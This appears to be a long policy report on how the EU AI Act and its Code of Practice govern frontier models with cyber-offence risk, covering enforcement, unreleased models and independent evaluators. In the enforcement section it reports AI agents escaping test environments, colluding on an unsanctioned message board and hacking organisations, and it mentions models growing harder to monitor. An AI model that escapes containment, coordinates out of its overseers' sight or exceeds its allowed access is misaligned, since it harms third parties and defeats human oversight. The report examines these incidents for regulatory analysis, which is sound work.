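The example also shows a weakness in the Code, which sets no common figure for where tier 2 starts. The company itself chose ten exploits, but a less cautious competitor could choose 30 and keep the same model in tier 1. The competitor would have to justify its choice, and the AI Office could challenge it. Despite this weakness, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices".

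### Who has signed, and what follows for the others

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk, so that chapter has no practical effect on them yet. The chapter's chairs drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act.

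Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. TechInformed reported that the company called it too restrictive, and that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies. The Commission's later list still includes neither Meta nor any of the best-known Chinese developers.

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same legal duties as one that has. Under Articles 53 and 55, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Act does not define "adequate". A non-signatory could follow the Code's steps anyway, or use its own method and explain why it works equally well. If the company in the example had not signed, it would still have to test its model for offensive cyber capabilities, limit the danger and protect the weights. It would not have committed to using tiers or submitting a Model Report in the Code's format, but it would need other evidence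 to convince the Commission.

The Commission promises companies that sign the code of practice less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government objected that these advantages forced American companies to sign. Whether a company signs matters more now that the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

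Under the Code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Complying with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would carry more weight because it would create a legal presumption that the provider meets the duties the standard covers.

### What the action plan adds to these duties

The plan adds no duties for providers. Its passage on the risks of frontier AI only restates the duties above and the Commission's power to supervise them.

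In its press release, the European Commission says that advanced models must be evaluated before companies place them on the EU market. This is firmer than Article 55, which requires evaluation but does not specify when. Recital 114 mentions evaluation "in particular" before a model first reaches the market, and signatories to the Code have promised a full assessment by then.

The new elements (the criteria for external evaluators, the EU evaluation capacity and the Blueprint on structured access) are all forms of support, but they could affect what the existing duties require in practice. Signatories have to use "appropriate" safeguards, and Samwald and colleagues list staged access for vetted users as an example. In the plan, the European Commission expects the Blueprint to identify such measures. If it describes a workable way to vet users, a provider that releases a tier 2 model to everyone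 will find it harder to argue that no better safeguard was available.

The EU evaluation capacity could have a similar effect. When signatories identify risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office and from initiatives it has endorsed for that purpose. They could therefore have to consider a warning from the capacity about a new attack technique, provided the AI Office passes the warning on or endorses the capacity as a source.

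### The limits of the 10^25 threshold

In the plan, the Commission does not propose changing the 10^25 threshold, although the figure is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Better training methods let developers achieve the same ability with less computation. After a tenfold improvement, a model that once needed 5 × 10^25 operations to train would need 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, and could be just as good at writing exploits.

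The threshold also does not account for what happens after training. The European Commission accepted in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risk because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again after a failure, all of which help with hacking.

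As computing power gets cheaper, the threshold may also cover models that are far behind the frontier. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter wrote that the threshold may have been appropriate when only a handful of models exceeded it, but they doubted that it would remain so.

The Act partly allows for this, because the threshold is only a presumption. A model trained with less computation still legally counts as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and its provider must notify the Commission. But the provider has to judge its model's capabilities without a simple number to go by, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that they fall short of that level.

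Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and other indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. A benchmark for building exploits would be more relevant to cyber risk than a count of operations. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the Act was still 10^25 operations.

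Designation is the most direct remedy because the Commission can designate a model regardless of how much computation was used to train it. For example, a small company might train a general-purpose model with 4 × 10^24 operations, and independent tests might show that the model builds exploits as well as the leading models do. The scientific panel could alert the Commission, which could designate the model. The company would then have the same duties under Article 55 as the largest providers.

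This works only if somebody notices the model in time. If the company had published the weights, thousands of people might have copies before the Commission decided, and designating the model would not remove those copies.

The legal test may also cause problems, because a designated model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. ENISA expects open-weight models to match the mid-2026 frontier, but by then the most advanced models will be more capable. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could be well behind them and still be as dangerous to a hospital with unpatched software as Mythos was in April 2026. The Commission could rely on the model's impact instead, for example its number of users. On a literal reading of the test, though, designation becomes harder to justify as the gap to the frontier grows.

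Some models may fall outside these rules. The rules cover only general-purpose models, so a model that only finds and exploits flaws might not qualify. Someone could also further train an existing general-purpose model for hacking, which usually takes far less computation than building one. The European Commission's guidelines treat people who modify a model as providers only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*.

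The European Commission has said that the AI Office intends to clarify how it will classify models, drawing on research by the Joint Research Centre.

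## Enforcement of the AI Act, and whether it reaches models before release

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had questioned several developers but not announced a formal case or a fine. The first cases will probably concern AI agents, models connected to tools that let them act, for example by running commands on a computer. During tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, agents hacked other organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model while it is still being tested.

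### From a question to a fine

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. A national regulator that is worried about a model has to ask the Commission to act. Under Article 89, companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office. The Office also has a tool for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026).

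The scientific panel, which has 60 members, can send the Commission an alert under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that this needs a simple majority and that the panel must set out the facts and the reasons for the alert. The Commission can respond with any of the first four powers below, but can also use them without an alert.

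| Power | Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | Demand documents and answers from the provider | The request must give its purpose, legal basis and deadline |
| Evaluate the model | 92 | Get access and test the model, itself or through independent experts | The information was insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
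| Require mitigation | 93 | Tell the provider to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | Limit its supply in the EU or take it off the market | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the provider | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

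The Act calls several of these powers "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing to answer, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine on its own. The Commission could therefore fine a company without proving that its model was dangerous.

Many cases may end before that point. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requiring any measures. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 94 gives providers procedural rights, such as the chance to be heard.

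#### Access for an evaluation

Article 92 mentions access through source code and through APIs, the interfaces that let other software send requests to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can also ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while the model is running. It can ask for all the access the provider's own employees have.

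The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, welcomed these details when they were still in draft. It argued that testing through an API alone cannot identify some systemic risks, and that a precise list would help avoid long court disputes over access. The regulation also lets the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. A company could use such logs to learn which tests the Commission was running and prepare its model for them.

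#### Urgent measures, fines and the 2027 deadline

The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can stop a provider from making a model available if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears to have broken the Act.

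Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine, and this period restarts if it takes a step in the investigation, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

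The two upper limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover can be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with €50 million can be fined up to €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover.

Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to make a model comply with the Act if they placed it on the market before 2 August 2025. This extra time does not apply to models first released in 2026, such as Mythos.

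### What the texts say about unreleased models

The European Commission says in its press release on the action plan that providers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. Technology companies dispute that the rules apply before launch, Bertuzzi reported on the day the plan came out. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had preferred evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory power. The companies therefore accept outside testing before release but dispute a regulator's authority over it.

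The companies' best argument is Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. On a literal reading, a model that has never left the laboratory is not yet a general-purpose model under the Act, so Article 55 does not apply to it.

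The Commission can point to several texts on the other side:

- The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 can begin before training starts, which would make little sense if the Act ignored every unreleased model.
- Recital 114, besides favouring evaluation before release, expects continuous work on systemic risks throughout a model's life.
- The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first and usually longest phase of training. Whatever the provider does to the model afterwards belongs to the same life cycle.

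The Code of Practice fits both readings. Signatories run lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release, but they normally don't have to send the AI Office their Model Report until the day of release. The AI Office therefore does most of its checking after release, when signatories have already done most of the work.

Article 2(8) is binding law, whereas recitals and guidelines are not. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret an article but does not let them override it. Under the reasoning in *Dansk Rørindustri*, the guidelines may limit what the Commission can do, but they do not bind the Court. The companies therefore have the stronger case when nobody outside the laboratory has used the model. Their case weakens once the model, or an earlier version of it, reaches customers.

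#### A public release

If a company opens a new model to everyone in the EU on 1 March, it must have evaluated the model and reduced its risks by that day. Testing takes several weeks, so the company has to start well before March. If it launches an untested model, it breaks the Act on the first day. The Commission's press release is therefore right about the practical effect, even though Article 55 sets no date for the evaluation.

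The companies and the Commission disagree about whether the AI Office could demand access to a model before its launch, for example if it heard that the model could write exploits for hospital software. The companies would say no, because the model was still in testing, while the Commission would say that the model's life cycle had already begun.

Interim measures seem suited to this situation, but they require an apparent infringement. If the duties in Article 55 had not yet begun, the clearest infringement would be a failure to notify the Commission of the model under Article 52. A company could also argue that the implementing regulation is meant to set procedures, and that the Commission cannot use it to block launches if the Act itself gives it no power to do so.

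#### A release to selected partners

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The AI Act's definition of "placing on the market" sets no minimum number of customers, so a provider that gives one French bank access as part of its business has probably placed the model on the EU market, even if the bank pays nothing. All the duties in Article 55 would then apply.

If every partner is American and uses the model only in the United States, the provider can argue that it has not supplied the model in the EU. The partners may well use it to repair software that runs in European hospitals, but that makes no difference because the definition depends on where the provider supplies the model.

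A provider might also describe the release as a test. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model is placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and partners who use a model to find flaws in their live products are doing more than testing it. However, the Act defines real-world testing only for AI systems, so a court would have to decide whether real-world testing of a model on its own also falls outside the exemption.

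Under these rules, a company that wants to put off its EU duties has a reason to give European partners access last, while the Commission wants them to have it sooner. The Blueprint on structured access cannot remove that incentive because it is only guidance.

#### A model used only inside the company

A company may keep its most capable model for its own staff. The Act covers a provider's own use under the term "putting into service", but only for AI systems. An AI agent usually contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system, according to the European Commission's service desk for the Act. A company that runs agents in its Paris office may therefore have put a system into service. The rules for systems would then apply, but it is unclear whether Article 55 would.

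Recital 97 says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential for a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

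A model that checks every message sent to a public chatbot would probably meet that test. A model that only suggests experiments to the company's researchers probably would not, unless a court gave great weight to the word "always". A model that writes most of the code for the company's products falls between these two, because the products depend on it in one sense but customers never use it.

The largest gap in the Commission's position concerns internal models. An internal model may be better at hacking than any model on sale, yet it is unclear whether the duties in Article 55, including the duty to protect a model against theft, apply to it. The AI Office might also depend on a whistleblower to learn what such a model can do.

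### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests.

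Neither company had meant to supply anything to anyone, so the Act's exclusion for testing is important here. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report in which lawyers and the Commission disagreed about the exclusion. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

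An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this and told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

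The comparison is a good reason for regulators to care about what happens in laboratories, but it does not show that the AI Act applies there. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on the EU market, but its exclusion for testing applies until someone places the model on the market or puts it into service. An agent that escapes and does harm before anyone has supplied it can therefore still fall under the exclusion.

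The Commission would have a stronger argument if the agents ran on a version of a model that was already on the EU market. Under the guidelines, later development belongs to the same model's life cycle, and Article 2(8) excludes only activity before the model reaches the market. The provider would then have had a continuing duty to assess and reduce the model's risks, including those that arose in its own tests. The argument depends on which training run the agents came from, but Euronews reports that the incidents happened before the models were on the market.

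That argument could also work against the Commission. If a new version is legally the same model as its predecessor, a company might claim the 2027 deadline for a version released in 2026, provided the first version came out before August 2025.

#### From voluntary talks to formal questions

On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission said it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* for Reuters. It first used the new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen did not name the developers.

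OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and becoming harder to monitor.

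The Commission's later questions were more specific. According to a report by the news service Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

The Commission can use these questions to collect evidence under Article 91 now. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and how they assess risk and secure their systems is relevant to those models too. The Commission can leave the dispute over testing and Article 2(8) until it wants to impose a measure or a fine. A company could still object that a particular question concerned only an unreleased model.

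#### Whether the rules and the AI Office are adequate

*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Scannell told Euronews that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. Virkkunen's claim holds only if the courts accept the Commission's reading of the Act. Otherwise the Commission could act against a company for releasing a badly tested model, but not for poorly run tests of a dangerous model.

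Three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have called for stronger action in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They ask the Commission to follow its questions with whatever further steps it needs, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those claims, for instance about computing power and test results.

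Before the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in Agence Europe. Fortune reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The staff have to cover all providers of general-purpose models and risks well beyond hacking, so they would probably struggle to run several full evaluations at once. The regulation on evaluations allows the Commission to appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, which should help.

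#### The formal investigations reported in December

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption for research. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

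Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found an infringement. It could still close the cases, accept binding commitments or send preliminary findings. If it fined either company over the escapes and the company appealed, the EU's courts could decide how far Article 2(8) protects testing. Accepting commitments instead might improve safety sooner, but it would leave that question open.

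## Independent evaluation of models for cyber risk

External evaluators are organisations independent of a model's provider that test the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. They already test the most capable models for cyber risk, but mostly because providers invite them. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk but does not mention external evaluators, which are covered mainly by the voluntary Code of Practice. The action plan adds criteria for evaluators and EU funding for a European one, but providers still choose who tests their models.

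### The rule in the Code of Practice

Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to use adequately qualified independent external evaluators in addition to their own testers. The duty applies separately to each systemic risk, so a model might need outside tests for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation.

An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the provider in its finances, operations or management, and the provider does not control its conclusions. To qualify, it must also know the risk well, have experience in evaluating models and keep information secure. If it needs to see commercial secrets, it must agree to protect them. The definition does not require evaluators to be European or private, so a British government institute can probably qualify.

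The provider must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Access can include the model's chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chain of thought is the intermediate text a model produces while working on a problem. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. In practice, external evaluators often get limited access, which makes their tests less rigorous.

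#### When a provider can do without an external evaluator

A provider can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the provider must not foresee any materially different way the new model could do harm. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing chatbot could meet these conditions, but the model in the earlier example, which wrote 14 exploits and moved up a tier, could not.

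The other exemption applies if the provider searches early for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. The provider can then proceed, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface argued for a similar rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a four-week search. It reasoned that there were still few evaluators and that new ones needed some certainty before entering the market. A provider could exploit the exemption by offering terms that good evaluators would reject and then reporting that it had found nobody.

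A provider could also use the two exemptions one after the other. If it finds no evaluator for one model, judges the risk acceptable and releases the model, that model can become the reference for the next one, and neither model would have had outside testing. The provider cannot use the first model as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

#### What the AI Office receives

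Under Measure 7.4, signatories must include any available reports from external evaluators in the Model Report they send to the AI Office. They must also explain their choice of evaluator. If they used none, they must state which exemption applied and why, so the Office also learns when nobody outside the company has tested a model.

Appendix 3.5 does not bind Meta or other providers that have not signed the Code. But Article 55 requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to use state-of-the-art evaluation methods, and the Commission could argue that these now include external evaluation. In the plan, the Commission calls external evaluation an emerging best practice. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* goes further and cites Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, as the basis for involving external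 evaluators.

### What a cyber evaluation measures

A cyber evaluation measures how much a model could help an attacker and how well the provider's safeguards prevent this. Tasks can range from finding a flaw in a short piece of code to breaking into a simulated company network in many steps.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete without human help. According to the European Commission's summary in the plan, this length has been doubling over months rather than years in controlled tests, and the pace may be increasing.

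Researchers usually define a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to complete it. They give a model many tasks of different lengths, record how often it succeeds, and estimate the length at which it succeeds in, say, half its attempts. If that length were one hour today and doubled every six months, it would be four hours in a year and 16 hours in two years. Successive models are easier to compare on this measure than on a fixed set of short tasks, which stops being informative once the best models solve all of them.

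The result depends heavily on how many attempts the testers allow. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to exploit a flaw, a single test would probably miss this ability, but over 50 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An attacker who can make 50 attempts may need only one to work. Evaluators therefore need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, which the Code requires providers to supply. They also need engineers to inspect the results, because a software bug or a refusal can make a capable model look weak.

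Even a careful test can overstate or understate the risk a model poses in the real world. A simulated network may have no security staff watching it, so a model might do better there than against a well-defended bank. It might do worse if the testers give it poorer tools than criminals would. The Code of Practice therefore requires tests to be a reasonable guide to real-world behaviour. Providers can help show that they are by documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions.

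### The criteria for evaluators

The AI Office started work on criteria for evaluators before the Commission promised them in the plan. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), dated 12 June, invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of evaluators that providers engage. Applicants had nine days to respond and needed experience in evaluating general-purpose models or a strong record of work on AI governance. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the online workshop on 15 July, eight days after the Commission presented the plan.

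At the workshop, the Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission says the proposal received positive feedback, questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifications and criteria for scoring financial and management independence.

The Office responded in a report published on 21 October, but said its position was a current view that may change as the field develops. Evaluators and providers can use the report to prepare, but they do not yet have settled criteria. The caveat also makes it harder to argue, under the reasoning in *Dansk Rørindustri*, that the Commission has already bound itself to the position in the report.

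Scores could give the Office more information than a list of approved evaluators. For example, an evaluator might be excellent at testing exploits but earn most of its income from one AI company. But a provider choosing an evaluator would still need to know what score is good enough.

#### Money and conflicts of interest

Funding is probably the hardest part of independence, because testing is expensive and the companies with the most money are the ones whose models need testing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for AI companies not to own or govern evaluation organisations. It also calls for the two to have no other significant business with each other, and for no payment to depend on the findings.

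The Forum has a separate, more detailed standard for independence, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard allows the Forum's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose access to the next model if they write a critical report.

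The AI Office should take these gaps seriously, although they do not prove that any particular evaluation was biased. The Code's definition of independence concerns the evaluator's relationship with the provider. An evaluator might meet it even if most of its money came from a donor who owned shares in that provider, unless its conflict-of-interest policy ruled out such funding.

OpenAI has published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including allowing time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for cyber risk, because publishing a way round a model's safeguards would help criminals until the company fixed the problem. But a company that could extend the delay indefinitely could suppress an embarrassing result.

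#### Evaluators inside the company

The AI Office plans to discuss publication at another workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, of 27 November 2026, concerns "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office wants to know when, and for how long, a provider could delay or redact these evaluators' findings. It also asks whether a regulator should grade evaluators. It may discuss rotating them or requiring cooling-off periods, which would address some of the conflicts that Bak-Coleman describes.

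Embedded evaluators might also get access to models that a company uses only internally. It is unclear whether Article 55 covers these models, so an agreement with the company may be the quickest way for outsiders to test them. The company could still refuse, or choose not to renew the agreement when it expires.

### The EU evaluation capacity

In the plan, the Commission promises a dedicated funding call for an EU evaluation capacity, a body or consortium that would test AI models. It must cover cybersecurity and may cover other risks, such as the misuse of biology. The capacity would assess what models can do and whether their safeguards work, help providers comply with the AI Act, and give early warning of new risks. It is separate from the planned testing platform for AI in cyber defence.

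The European Commission argues that the EU urgently needs some of this expertise within its borders, because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based elsewhere. It expects this capacity to build on knowledge in the Member States.

The EU has also funded research into evaluation methods. CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* describes a Horizon Europe topic for projects that develop benchmarks to uncover hidden capabilities, and these projects may cover cybersecurity threats. They can supply tests, but the evaluation capacity would also need a permanent team that can run them on a new model within a few weeks.

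It is unclear whether the funding call has opened. On 17 November 2026 the Commission opened two Horizon Europe calls with 12 topics, together worth €297 million. The summary in its announcement, *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond*, mentions frontier AI with "safety by design" but not evaluation capacity.

The plan sets a 2027 deadline for the capacity but gives no budget. The November calls stay open for four months, and the Commission must then choose among the proposals and sign grant agreements. If the call for the capacity opened in early 2027 and followed a similar timetable, the winner would struggle to test its first model before the end of the year.

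### How the three kinds of evaluation differ in law

A test commissioned by a provider, an evaluation ordered by the Commission under Article 92 and a test by the new capacity would have different legal effects, even if all three used the same tasks.

| | Testing commissioned by the provider | Evaluation under Article 92 | Work by the EU evaluation capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | The provider, usually to follow the Code | The Commission, through the AI Office | Probably the provider, which can choose the capacity as its external evaluator |
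| Who pays | Usually the provider, which must supply adequate resources under the Code | Presumably the Commission, for its own staff and any experts it appoints | EU funding will help set it up; the plan does not specify who will pay for each evaluation |
| Who gets access | The evaluator, on terms agreed with the provider | AI Office staff or independent experts, whom the provider must admit | The capacity's evaluators, apparently only if the provider agrees |
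| What follows in law | Any available report goes to the AI Office with the Model Report | The Commission can require mitigation or restrict the model if the legal conditions are met | No certificate or order; a report can support compliance and reach the AI Office in the same way as other external reports |

The European Commission says the capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body". In EU product law, such a body checks whether a product meets legal requirements, and makers of some products need its certificate before selling them. Under the AI Act, these bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems but not general-purpose models. The capacity therefore could not approve a model for sale or keep it off the market.

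A bad result could still lead to enforcement. Suppose the capacity finds that a model writes working exploits for hospital software despite its safeguards, and the provider releases it anyway. The AI Office would receive any available report with the Model Report and could use it to justify an evaluation under Article 92. If that evaluation confirmed the problem, the Commission could require stronger safeguards. The earlier report would also help show that the provider had acted intentionally or negligently, which is a condition for a fine.

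The Commission might want to appoint the capacity's staff as its own experts under Article 92. The plan does not discuss this, and the AI Office excluded the requirements for those experts from its July workshop. Evaluators who had already tested a model for its provider would also be poorly placed to judge it for the regulator.

### Whether Europe needs its own evaluators

The capacity could make it harder for providers to avoid outside testing. If a qualified, publicly funded evaluator were available, a provider could hardly rely on the exemption for those that search for an evaluator and fail to find one. Public money could also make the evaluator less dependent on AI companies and their investors, though this benefit would shrink if it had to earn much of its income from the providers it tested.

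But the provider would still choose the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation and funding. The plan also offers funding and criteria, but a provider could choose a less demanding evaluator that met the criteria instead of the evaluation capacity.

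Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic preferred AISI because it has no regulatory power. Companies may share more about an unfinished model with an institute that cannot fine them, and better access usually leads to better tests. The capacity could not fine them either, but companies may still see it as part of the regulator because the Commission would fund it and expects it to support the AI Office's work.

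The regulator may still see the results if a company chooses AISI, because a signatory that uses AISI as its external evaluator under the Code must give the AI Office any available report. The companies' preference is also weak evidence that powers are unnecessary, since companies have an interest in avoiding them. The AI Act allows voluntary testing first and lets the Commission use its Article 92 powers if cooperation fails.

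AISI makes a different argument for testing by state bodies, that they have unique expertise in using information relevant to national security. For cyber risk, that information could include what intelligence services know about other states' attack methods. Intelligence in the EU remains mainly with the Member States, so the capacity would probably need their help to match this expertise.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that European evaluation and access processes could duplicate those of partners such as the United States. If the processes differed significantly, companies might face several inconsistent procedures, and defenders might wait longer for useful tools. Each additional evaluation also takes time from engineers who know the model. But the Code does not require a European evaluator, so European evaluation capacity would not add a compulsory step. A second team can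 also find problems that the first one missed, and the AI Evaluator Forum recommends using several evaluation organisations with different expertise.

Evaluators could avoid much of the unnecessary repetition by agreeing on common methods. The AI Office already works on such methods with AISI and other public institutes in the Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which AISI coordinates. If members trusted one another's results on standard tests, the European capacity could focus on less studied risks, such as attacks on equipment used mainly in European hospitals and power grids.

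European expertise would not guarantee access to American models. The US order of June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, so a European team could not have tested Fable 5 or Mythos 5 while the order was in force. The team could, however, download and test open-weight models without the developer's permission. If it found a dangerous one, it could warn the AI Office.

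## Access to restricted models for European defenders

EU law can require a developer to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but in the action plan the Commission identifies no law that requires the developer to let European defenders use it. The Commission proposes to address this with the Blueprint, guidance on structured access, which means releasing a model to selected users under conditions. It intends to finish the Blueprint by the end of 2026. No draft or final text was easy to find in early December, so the action plan is still the best guide to what the Blueprint will contain.

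Article 92 of the AI Act comes closest to a right of access, since it lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. AI Office staff could use that power to measure how well a model writes exploits, but it would not entitle them to pass the model on to a hospital that wanted to check its own systems. Competition law occasionally obliges a dominant company to supply a customer, but the Commission does not invoke it here. A developer with strong rivals and a safety reason for refusing would also have a good defence.

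### How ENISA got access to Mythos

Anthropic decided who could join Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with selected partners. European pressure for access grew in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools and asked for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks with the EU. Osborne added that the company had begun contacting Member States, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access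 to new model*.

Anthropic made its offer after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. ENISA would be the first EU agency to get Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). CPO Magazine reported that Anthropic confirmed on 2 June that it was adding 150 organisations, including ENISA, in some 15 countries to Glasswing.

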